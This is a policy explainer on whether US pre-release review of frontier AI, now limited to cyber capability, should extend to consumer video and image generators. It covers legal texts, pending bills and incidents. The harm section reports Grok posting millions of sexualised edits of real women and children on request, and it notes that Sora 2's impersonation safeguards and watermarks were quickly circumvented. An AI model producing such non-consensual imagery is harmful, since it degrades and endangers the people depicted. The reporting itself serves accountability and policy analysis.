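# Should federal review of frontier AI models cover consumer video and image generators?

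## Frontier models, video generators and review before release

Since June 2026 the United States government has run a programme to examine the most capable AI models before release. Participation is nominally voluntary, and the examiners concentrate on what a model could do in a cyber attack. Products that generate realistic images or video from text raise other concerns: faked footage of politicians, scams that imitate a relative's voice, and fake sexual images of real people. Whether federal review should also cover those products depends a good deal on what the government would be reviewing, so this section begins by defining the terms.

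A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models in use, so which models qualify changes as AI advances. "General-purpose" means that one model can write, program, reason and often handle pictures as well. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) describes two ways to define the term. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, compares a general-purpose model with all those that have been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a model can qualify without being the best available. Legislators in the European Union, California and New York instead use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) needed to train a model. Executive Order 14409, which governs the federal programme, defines a covered frontier model as one that the government has designated for review.

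A consumer generator is a product open to the public that makes realistic video or images from text, pictures or sound. Because it is defined as a product and a frontier model is defined as a model, a rule written for one does not apply neatly to the other.

### From prompt to clip

Most video generators whose developers have published their methods rely on a technique called diffusion. In training, the developer takes a very large collection of captioned clips, compresses each one and mixes random noise into it. The network has to predict the noise, and training adjusts its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until the predictions are good. Making a new clip then runs in the other direction:

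1. A text encoder, itself a small network, converts the prompt into a list of numbers.
2. The computer fills a compressed block of data, standing for the entire clip, with pure noise.
3. The network estimates the noise in the block, given the prompt, and subtracts some of it. After a few dozen rounds of this a scene has emerged.
4. A decoder expands the block into full-size frames.

Because the network processes many frames together, a face has a fair chance of staying the same from the first second to the tenth. A separate model can add sound to the finished clip, or the same process can generate both sound and pictures. Seedance 2.0, a video model from the Chinese company ByteDance, uses a single process for both. ByteDance has not disclosed the model's architecture, but *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes its inputs and outputs. A user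 can supply text along with up to three video clips, nine images and three audio recordings. The model returns 4 to 15 seconds of video with lip-synced dialogue, effects and music, and it produces several camera shots and the cuts between them in a single pass. It can also edit or extend an existing video, or replace the person in it with someone from a photograph.

Video generators still make errors often enough to annoy people who make a living from their output. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a Chinese trade comparison from November 2026, lists the usual complaints: a lead actor's face changes between shots, noodles twirl unnaturally, and shop signs are full of malformed characters.

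The uploaded photograph matters most for the question of review because it gives the network a person's likeness, meaning a recognisable face, body or voice. None of the four steps checks whether that person agreed. A sexual or nude image of a real person, made or shared without consent, is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and the network produces it by the same computation as a harmless image. Training can make a network worse at producing some kinds of output, but software and people around the network have to check for consent.

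### Model, system, product

In this section, "model" means the trained network. "System" means the network plus its filters and tools, such as a classifier that rejects certain prompts. "Product" means what a user opens and pays for.

Suppose a company trains one multimodal model, which handles several kinds of data such as text, code and images. The company can use the model, with identical parameters, in a coding agent that writes and runs programs, a chatbot, and a tool that generates images from text prompts. The coding agent might worry hardly anyone except a cybersecurity examiner. That examiner might have no concerns about the image tool, but a school principal might.

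Companies already sell their models in roughly this way. On 4 November 2026 OpenAI released Images 2.6, an image generator, in its chatbot ChatGPT, in its coding agent Codex and through its API, which lets other companies build the model into their own software. Google has gone further towards merging the categories. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* describes Omni, a video generator, as combining the reasoning of Gemini, the company's general-purpose model family, with the ability to create. The same page lists Veo, an older line of video models, under "specialized models". A reviewer could plausibly conclude that Omni is a general-purpose model and that Veo is not.

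The system layer matters because it can differ between products that use the same model. ByteDance offers Seedance 2.0 inside CapCut, a video-editing app with a reported 736 million monthly users on mobile. CapCut's filters block uploaded images that contain real faces or copyrighted characters. Its outputs also carry an invisible watermark, one kind of provenance marking (visible labels, hidden watermarks or metadata showing that AI made the content). But ByteDance also sells the model through its own cloud services and through outside firms such as Higgsfield.ai, and according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, it is unclear whether the safeguards extend to clips made through those firms. An examiner who tested only CapCut could therefore pass a model that other sellers offer with weaker protection, while one who tested only the model without filters could fail it even though most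 people use it with them.

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, run them on their own machine and alter them. The developer's filters then apply only to users who choose to keep them, so any remaining protection has to come from the parameters themselves.

### What "review" can mean

Pre-deployment review is an examination of a model or product, by or for the government, before its release. People use the term for arrangements that vary widely in strictness.

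The lightest requirement is notice. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the compute threshold for the law's strictest tier, as Rijo explains. The Commission then knows the model exists, but the notice does not by itself lead to testing.

A duty to publish requires more documentation from developers, but still no access to their models. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger. Because incident reports come after something has gone wrong, they can supplement review before release but cannot replace it.

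The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute test models before release by agreement with the developers. Much of this work is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system produce harmful output. OpenAI reported 5,000 hours of red-teaming for GPT-5, which it launched in August 2025, shared among partners that included both institutes. Testers can tell the developer what they found, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

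Under a licensing system, a developer may not release a model until an agency approves it, which is how the United States treats new medicines. Requiring a licence for a tool that makes pictures and films comes close to prior restraint, a government bar on expression before it is published, which American courts are very reluctant to allow.

Whether testing is compulsory and whether the government can block a release are separate choices. A law could require developers to submit a model for testing and wait, say, thirty days, then let them release it whatever the testers found. An argument against licensing is therefore not necessarily an argument against compulsory testing. A company may also feel pressure to take part in voluntary testing, particularly if it hopes to sell to the government that is asking.

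Policymakers would also have to choose what the tests cover. Frontier developers now test for meaningful help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, skill at cyber attacks, and the capacity to act beyond human control. These categories do not include sexual deepfakes. Examiners of a consumer generator would need other tests, such as how often its filters block requests for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) or whether its watermark survives a screenshot. Developers have some experience with this. Before releasing its video model Sora 2, OpenAI had its own red-teamers look for new problems, and it named non-consensual use of likeness and misleading videos among the risks. It then launched by limited invitation, restricted uploads of images showing photorealistic people, barred video uploads and set stricter moderation for content involving minors. Nearly all of those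 measures belong to the system or the product, so a test of the network alone would not have covered them.

### The market in late 2026

Google leads in video. Arena (2026), a site where people compare two clips without knowing which models made them, had gathered nearly a million votes on 51 text-to-video models by 1 December. These are its top eight, plus the highest-ranked open-weight model.

| Rank | Model | Developer | Rating |
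|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | Google | 1,541 |
| 2 | Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | Google | 1,514 |
| 3 | Gemini Omni Flash | Google | 1,511 |
| 4 | Kling 4.0 | Kuaishou | 1,505 |
| 5 | Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | SpaceXAI | 1,487 |
| 6 | Seedance 2.5 | ByteDance | 1,487 |
| 7 | Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | 1,480 |
| 8 | Wan 3.0 | Alibaba | 1,476 |
| 11 | MiniMax H3 (open-weight) | MiniMax | 1,456 |

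The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which the gap between two scores translates into an expected share of wins. Omni leads its predecessor by 27 points, so voters should prefer it about 54% of the time. It leads MiniMax H3 by 85 points, so voters should prefer it about 62% of the time. MiniMax H3, which anyone can download, should therefore win nearly four in ten comparisons against the best commercial model. It also came first on a second blind ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, which covers clips made from a starting image, though only 13 points separated it from fifth place. Both rankings measure what viewers like, not how well a clip would deceive someone who was not expecting a fake, though the two are presumably related to some extent.

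Half of the top eight come from Chinese companies, which are also attracting investment. Kling, the video business of the Chinese company Kuaishou, closed an outside funding round in early November at a valuation of about $18 billion, according to DoNews. The ranking also changes quickly. Seedance 2.0 led Arena's text-to-video ranking in the spring of 2026 but was seventh by December. Prices are falling too. *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced 15-second clips and a 30% price cut on 5 November. A six-month review would often end after customers had moved on to other models.

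The evidence on still images is less clear. In February 2026 OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 led Arena's text-to-image ranking, with two versions of Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image behind it, according to a copy of the table in OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena*. By the last week of November the best-placed Chinese model, ByteDance's new Seedream 5.5, was eleventh, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

OpenAI's Sora, a well-known video generator whose app let users make short videos and scroll through other people's, has left the consumer market. OpenAI announced the closure in March 2026, and its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives end dates of 26 April for the app and website and 24 September for the API. OpenAI made the decision for commercial reasons. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) described the company as short of chips and keen to concentrate on business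 customers, and CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* included a company statement that cited focus and growing demand for compute. Daily users had fallen from about a million at launch to under 500,000, while the service cost an estimated $1 million a day to run.

Sora may return, according to The Information's October report, *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. 杨 (2026), summarising the details in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, wrote that OpenAI was negotiating to hand Sora to a start-up for use in professional film tools. The start-up's founders include the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former research head, Bill Peebles. The parties had not agreed terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would get the model's parameters. If it does, a model that once ran a social video app will return in another company's product, for different customers. A review of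 the old app would reveal little about the new tool, even if the network were unchanged.

### Two separate questions

Any review scheme needs a deployment criterion, a test that decides which releases must be reviewed. The test could be based on training compute, the number of users, or the product's purpose. Choosing a test for video and image tools requires answering two questions, and people can easily answer one and think they have answered both.

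Whether the government should examine consumer generators before release depends on how serious the harm is, whether testers could spot it in advance, and whether laws that act after release already address it at lower cost.

Whether image tools need checking is a separate question from whether the frontier programme should check them. Someone could think the tools need checking but prefer that a consumer-protection agency do it, because they think examiners who specialise in cyber attacks have no particular skill with faces and voices. Someone else might oppose any review of image tools but accept that a model like Omni belongs in the frontier programme if its general abilities are strong enough. Federal examiners could then spend weeks testing a leading video generator without having it generate any video.

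## What the federal programme covers now

A company does not have to show a video generator to the federal government before launching it in the United States, and the current programme gives officials little reason to ask to see it. The programme selects models by their ability to carry out cyber attacks, which a tool that only makes clips lacks. This is fairly clear from the public text, but the White House has not published the detailed rules, and the definition in circulation comes from people who knew what officials told companies at a meeting in August.

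### How the scope narrowed

In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced Mythos, a model it withheld from general release because of its strong hacking abilities. The White House, which had spent the previous year removing rules on AI, began planning some of its own. By May it was considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new AI models before they reached the market, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, which cited the New York Times. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them.

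A rule covering "all new AI models" would include every image generator, along with many spam filters and weather models, though probably nobody intended it to be that broad. In the same article, Axios described the White House as a future gatekeeper for the most powerful models and reported that officials were concerned about software flaws. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June is narrower and provides for testing of cyber capability only. According to Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, officials had considered 90 days of testing before they settled on 30.

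### What the order provides

The programme is based on section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). That section gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create a test and a framework for using it.

Under Section 3(a), the departments must develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score different models. The tasks might include finding a flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it, but outsiders cannot check because the process is classified. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects the government's most sensitive networks,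 decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, but need not consult the Federal Trade Commission, which polices consumer fraud.

The clause applies to "AI models" and does not require them to be general-purpose, use a certain amount of training compute or have many users. Video generators are therefore not exempt as a type, but they fall outside the programme because they would fail the test. If a later video model could also write working exploits, the NSA's director could designate it without any change to the order.

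Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners", the organisations that will receive the model before the public does. Early access is meant to let organisations such as banks and power companies use the model to find security flaws in their own software before attackers have the same tool.

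The order gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". Journalists often describe this period instead as up to 30 days before public release, as 高 (2026) does in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If a developer planned to send a model to its partners on 1 March 2027, the government could have it from 30 January, but the public might not get it until April or later, because the order sets no length for the partner stage. The clause also does not specify what happens if the examiners find something alarming.

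Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits what officials can do under section 3, but section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company that felt coerced could not sue under section 3(c) alone.

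Section 4 of the order comes nearest to addressing consumer harm. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise certain AI-assisted crimes and lists statutes including those on identity fraud and wire fraud, which prosecutors could use against someone who clones a voice to empty a pensioner's bank account. But the instruction covers only people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or who use it during a computer break-in to commit another crime. A phone scam that involves no such break-in or damage is still illegal, but the order does not make it a priority. The order does not contain the words "image", "video" or "likeness".

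### The definition that companies heard in August

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. According to 高, officials went through it the next day with representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft.

According to Axios' *Scoop*, which drew on several people briefed on the meetings, a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. "Closed-source" means that the developer does not release the model's parameters. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

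A second account is narrower. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework covers only closed US models with state-of-the-art capabilities in cybersecurity and hacking, as measured by benchmarks. The difference could matter for video generators. A hostile intelligence service might use an excellent generator to fake a general's orders, and an official could call that a national security risk. The official would have a weak argument for covering the generator under Axios' wording, but none under the Journal's.

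The Journal's version fits the order better. Section 3(a) creates only a cyber benchmark, and section 3(b) does not let the framework designate models on other grounds, so "national security risks" probably means hacking ability. But officials can broaden an undefined term more easily when the public cannot read the document it comes from.

According to both accounts, the programme does not cover open models. Axios added that nothing in the framework should be interpreted as restricting open models after their release. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have argued for leaving open models alone on the grounds that they increase competition and help defenders. Those are stronger reasons to allow open models than to exempt them from testing before release, since a developer can withdraw a closed model after discovering a problem but cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

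If the programme were extended to video but still covered only closed US models, it would miss the Chinese models that make up half of Arena's top eight. It would exclude MiniMax H3 both because it is Chinese and because it is open. Even some large American companies might have nothing to submit, according to Ramkumar, including Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose AI business makes the video generator Grok Imagine. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the companies most likely to come under the framework.

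Axios also reported that the framework limits employees' access to the model during the review and requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses it. According to the same report, officials encouraged companies to send versions close to the final release, and several offices share the work with no single agency in charge. The preference for late versions would suit a consumer generator, because companies often add filters near the end of development. A month of high-security storage would be harder to justify for an app that makes novelty images or videos.

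### A rule that outsiders cannot read

The administration does not plan to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would receive the details. A White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the official did not name them (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

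Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked four agencies for the text on 7 August and sued them under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) points out that the order classifies only the benchmarking, and the group did not ask for the benchmarks. Its *Complaint* (2026) quotes a White House official who seemed to accept that the framework was not secret in the legal sense, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

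The government's position had changed by the autumn. It had reached an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, but on 30 October it declined to hand over the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and the index of records that came with it. The agencies had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. Three parts of the index are informative anyway:

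- The framework exists as a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly under Exemption 1, which protects classified national security information. That is hard to square with the official's remark in August.
- For the programme's legal authority, the government pointed to a draft executive order from 24 May, which includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The index does not identify a statute.
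- The other 28 records are messages to AI labs naming trusted partners that the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. They run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were approving partners more than a month before they finished the framework.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds in the documents it reviewed. Seven pages cannot hold very detailed rules, so much of the programme may depend on what officials and companies agree case by case. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, still listed which models the framework covers among the unknowns. The exclusion of video generators is therefore a strong inference from the order and press reports, but nobody outside the process can check it against the text.

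### How voluntary is it?

Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has made the fullest case that the programme amounts to licensing. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the center, he argues that the government now sets the standards models must meet, decides who gets them early and determines when the public can have them. In his view, these steps together created a licence, though no single one did. He relies mainly on two episodes in June.

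The first began ten days after Trump signed the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, sent Anthropic a directive about two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company had ninety minutes to comply, and access to both models stopped worldwide. According to Protect Democracy, the government had never before used that export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model. Mythos 5 came back first for a group of trusted partners, whom the government did not name. The bureau lifted all controls on 30 June.

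OpenAI then had a new model, GPT-5.6, ready for release. It showed the government its plans and, at the government's request, launched the model on 26 June to only a small group of partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and described the release as a "limited preview instead of the open access launch we were planning on". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

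The Anthropic case shows that the government can take a model off the market quickly, but it does not show much about review before release. The public already had access to the models, and the directive came from export-control law, which section 3(c) of the order does not touch. The OpenAI case is closer to licensing. OpenAI wanted to release a model, the government asked it to wait, and it waited. No public document shows that it was legally required to do so. Conner's explanation, that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, seems plausible. Executives similarly told the Journal that skipping review under the finished framework would be risky, particularly if safety concerns emerged later. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the programme was a "soft compliance system" in which a company has no real room to refuse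 once the White House sees a national security risk.

Some of the criticism goes further than the evidence. On Protect Democracy's own site, Allen (2026) claims in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products. In the two June cases, the government delayed or interrupted releases for roughly two to three weeks, then let them go ahead. Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He worries more that a president could use such power to favour political friends.

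"Licensing" is therefore too strong a word for what the law requires, though it comes close to describing practice for the three companies most likely to have covered models. A proposal to widen coverage by "inviting" the makers of video generators into the programme would sound mild, but those companies would have seen the same events in June and might not feel free to decline.

### Three products under the current wording

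The order and the reported framework give fairly different results for products that might look alike to a user.

Google's Veo is a useful example of a standalone video generator because it is closed, American and made by a company that the framework is likely to affect. It cannot search a bank's software for flaws, so it should score at or near zero on any sensible test of cyber capability, and the NSA's director would have no basis for designating it. That would be true even if it could produce a flawless fake of the president.

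If the director designates a general-purpose model that writes excellent code and can also generate video, the designation covers the whole model, so the government would receive the video ability too. The order neither forbids nor requires examiners to test whether the model will produce fake nude images, although the framework's terms of use might forbid it. The order also sets no threshold for a bad result. The video feature would probably have to wait up to 30 days, plus the partner stage, for the results of a hacking test.

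Section 3(b) refers to models "under development" and to their release, but makes no provision for features added later. A developer might release the designated model as a text and coding tool in March and switch on video in September. Officials could treat the September version as a new model, or decide that its cyber capabilities had not changed and leave it alone. The second option would better fit the order's purpose.

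Suppose a start-up pays for access to a designated model and uses it to build an app that puts users' friends into film scenes. The framework applies to AI developers and their models, so the start-up, which has trained no model, has nothing to submit. It may have to wait for the model's general release, because the order reserves early access for trusted partners who will help "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure", and the start-up is unlikely to become one. After that release, it can launch the app whenever it likes.

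Federal examiners could spend the full 30 days with the underlying model and never see the app's own safeguards, such as a check that the friend has agreed. If the start-up fine-tuned the model by training it further on its own data, the start-up might also count as a developer, but the order does not settle this. A model fine-tuned for film scenes would presumably be no better at hacking than the original.

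### Coverage in the pending bills

Congress has not passed a law on pre-deployment review, but members have introduced bills with their own definitions of what the government should oversee. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July, and it was referred to committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsors the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025.

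| Bill | Test for coverage | Main duty | Would a standalone video generator qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | General-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish safety plans and reports; outside assessment for the largest developers | Probably not, at any size |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Any AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company has at least $500 million a year in gross revenue from it | Be able to shut the system down | Yes, if it costs enough to develop and brings in enough revenue |
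| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Take part in federal evaluation before deployment | Yes, if it is large enough |

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as a foundation model above a compute threshold. A foundation model must be "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". A video generator probably meets the first condition but would probably fail the second, because everything it produces is video. A company's lawyers might find it harder to argue that it fails the third if it can also edit footage, animate photographs and add speech, but a model must meet all three conditions. The bill as posted prints the compute threshold as "10✖26", which would be 260 operations. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the intended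 figure, 10²⁶.

A multimodal model such as Gemini Omni could well count as a frontier model under this bill if it used enough compute. Its developer would have to publish a report at or before release that lists, among other things, each "output modality", so the public would at least learn that the model makes video. The required risk assessments would have little to do with fake footage. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon, serious misconduct by an AI acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A person who uses a generator to make NCII or run a scam is overseeing it, so the misconduct condition would not be met. Even a fake video that cut the value of a company's shares by billions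 would not count, because the definition of property excludes "the loss of value of equity".

Under the bill, a developer would have to publish a new report before or when it deploys a "substantial modification". A feature added later would count only if it made a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, which switching on video rarely would. The bill would also change what the government could do in a repeat of the Anthropic episode. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to give written reasons and defend them in court, and no federal official could act on those grounds in any other way. States would keep their power to regulate how people use AI.

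The AI Kill Switch Act does not require a system to be general-purpose. It covers "an artificial intelligence system developed utilizing a quantity of computing power" worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. That is probably close to the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. "Developed" may also be broader than "trained", since a company runs many experiments before the final training run.

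A sufficiently expensive video generator would therefore be covered technology, regardless of its hacking capabilities. The revenue test would exclude many such generators. It counts gross revenue from the technology itself in the previous calendar year, so a large company with an unprofitable video app could still be a covered entity if the app sold enough. A new product would have no revenue from the previous year to count. The bill also applies to a company that operates a system incorporating covered technology and offers it to others. A very successful app built on someone else's model could qualify on that basis under the bill, but not under the executive order.

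This bill would not require covered models to be reviewed before release. Rep. Lieu's office presents it as a response to AI that takes actions and can "go rogue". Most of its provisions concern shutdown, but one clause would also require companies to be able to suspend an account that they or the Secretary of Homeland Security identify as posing a risk of "a violation of law". That would include the account of someone who used a covered generator to make illegal sexual images. The clause is therefore more relevant to consumer generators than anything in the executive order, although it would apply after the product was on sale.

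Of the three bills, only Hawley and Blumenthal's would make federal testing a condition of release. It would bar developers from deploying an "advanced artificial intelligence system" without taking part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. The bill defines these systems by training compute and does not require them to be general-purpose. A video model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would therefore need evaluation just as a chatbot would, although nothing suggests that the senators had video generators in mind.

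Bills about fake likenesses, by contrast, generally put the duty on the person who makes the fake. For example, the law firm Steptoe's tracker of federal AI bills (2026) lists an AI Fraud Accountability Act that would prohibit certain kinds of digital impersonation. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors who reintroduce their bills could change the definitions.

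## What harm consumer generators do, and whether it is the kind review is for

Three launches between September 2025 and February 2026 shaped the argument about consumer generators: OpenAI's Sora 2, image editing by the chatbot Grok on the social network X, and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. Critics of Sora 2 objected mainly to fakes of real people, living and dead. The fight over Seedance was mostly about copyright. Grok let strangers edit photos of women and children to undress them, in public view, and researchers have counted its output on a larger scale than they have attempted for the other two.

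### Sora 2 and the call for a pause

OpenAI's launch post, *Sora 2 is here* (30 September 2025), introduced a video model with synchronised dialogue and sound effects, along with a new app. Users could put themselves into short videos, and a feature called "cameo" let them offer their likeness to other users. According to Axios, the app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had.

Users soon began depicting dead celebrities, who could not opt in. Fortune (2025) listed Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's presenter Mister Rogers among those shown doing outlandish things, and reported that OpenAI acted only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union. For example, the company paused depictions of King in mid-October after his daughter complained, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr.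 on Sora 2*.

On 10 November the consumer group Public Citizen wrote to Sam Altman asking OpenAI to withdraw Sora 2. The letter, *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025), is probably the closest a named party has come to asking for review of a consumer generator before release. The group called for a "measured, ethical, and transparent pre-deployment process" that would provide guarantees before any public launch. But it asked OpenAI to run that process, with help from lawyers, civil rights organisations and democracy advocates, and did not propose that a government agency examine the model. It sent copies to two congressional oversight committees and the Federal Trade Commission, which suggests that it saw a consumer-protection problem more than a security one.

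In the letter's most telling example, women opted into the cameo feature and other users put them into fetish videos that contained no nudity. A consent check at sign-up would not have prevented this, because the women had agreed to let people use their faces, and a nudity filter would have missed the videos. The letter also reported that researchers got past the app's safeguards against impersonation within 24 hours of launch, and that free online tools could remove its watermark in under four minutes.

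Other testers found that Sora 2 would make political fakes. In *OpenAI's Sora*, a test by the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) asked for videos supporting 20 false claims and got convincing ones for 16. Five of the 20 claims had come from Russian disinformation operations. All this is good evidence of what Sora 2 could produce for someone who was trying, but much weaker evidence of how many people were harmed, which Public Citizen did not estimate.

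OpenAI closed the Sora app in April 2026, but that did not settle the complaints. According to a summary of *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026), civil society groups objected that people harmed by the videos still had no redress.

### Seedance 2.0 and the studios

ByteDance released its video generator Seedance 2.0 on 12 February 2026. Within a day, users had made videos of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt and of a rewritten ending to the television series *Stranger Things*. Disney, Netflix, Sony and two other studios sent ByteDance cease-and-desist letters. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, then sent its own, its first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0*.

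Senators Marsha Blackburn, Republican of Tennessee, and Peter Welch, Democrat of Vermont, went further in March and told ByteDance to shut the model down immediately. Their letter (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’*, 2026) mentions likeness rights and "deepfake abuses", but nearly all of it concerns stolen creative work. It cites one user who claimed to have copied the most expensive shot in the film *F1* for nine cents.

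ByteDance did not shut the model down, but on 17 August it signed an agreement with the association on stronger copyright safeguards for Seedance and its image generator Seedream, according to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026). TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026) reported that the next version may arrive then.

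Copyright is a weak reason for federal review before release. The studios could identify the copies, put a price on them and get a large company to negotiate within six months, and money can compensate them for most of what they lost. The actors whose faces appeared in the clips have a better claim to special protection, but they too are rich and well represented compared with most of the people Grok showed undressed in its images.

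### Grok on X

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned X. In December 2025 xAI let it edit pictures. A user on X could reply to a stranger's photograph with an instruction such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the result in the same thread. Use rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

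On 8 January X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. The following week it said it would no longer let anyone use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website. Several countries banned Grok, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported on 19 January that Grok was still operating in the United States with little government intervention. The authorities there had, however, opened an investigation.

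Several groups tried to measure what Grok had made:

- Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, had a Google model classify 20,000 images and checked 100 of them by hand.
- The Times ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find women and one to detect sexual content, and then reviewed a selection manually.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, used an AI tool on a random sample of 20,000, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains.
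- The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh monitored the account for 24 hours. Her count appears in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).
- Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied public conversations with Grok after X had imposed its restrictions.

| Who counted | Dates | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
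| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% of images |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million over nine days |
| CCDH | 29 December to about 9 January | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65%, or about 3 million |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |
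| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied | About 3% of image conversations |

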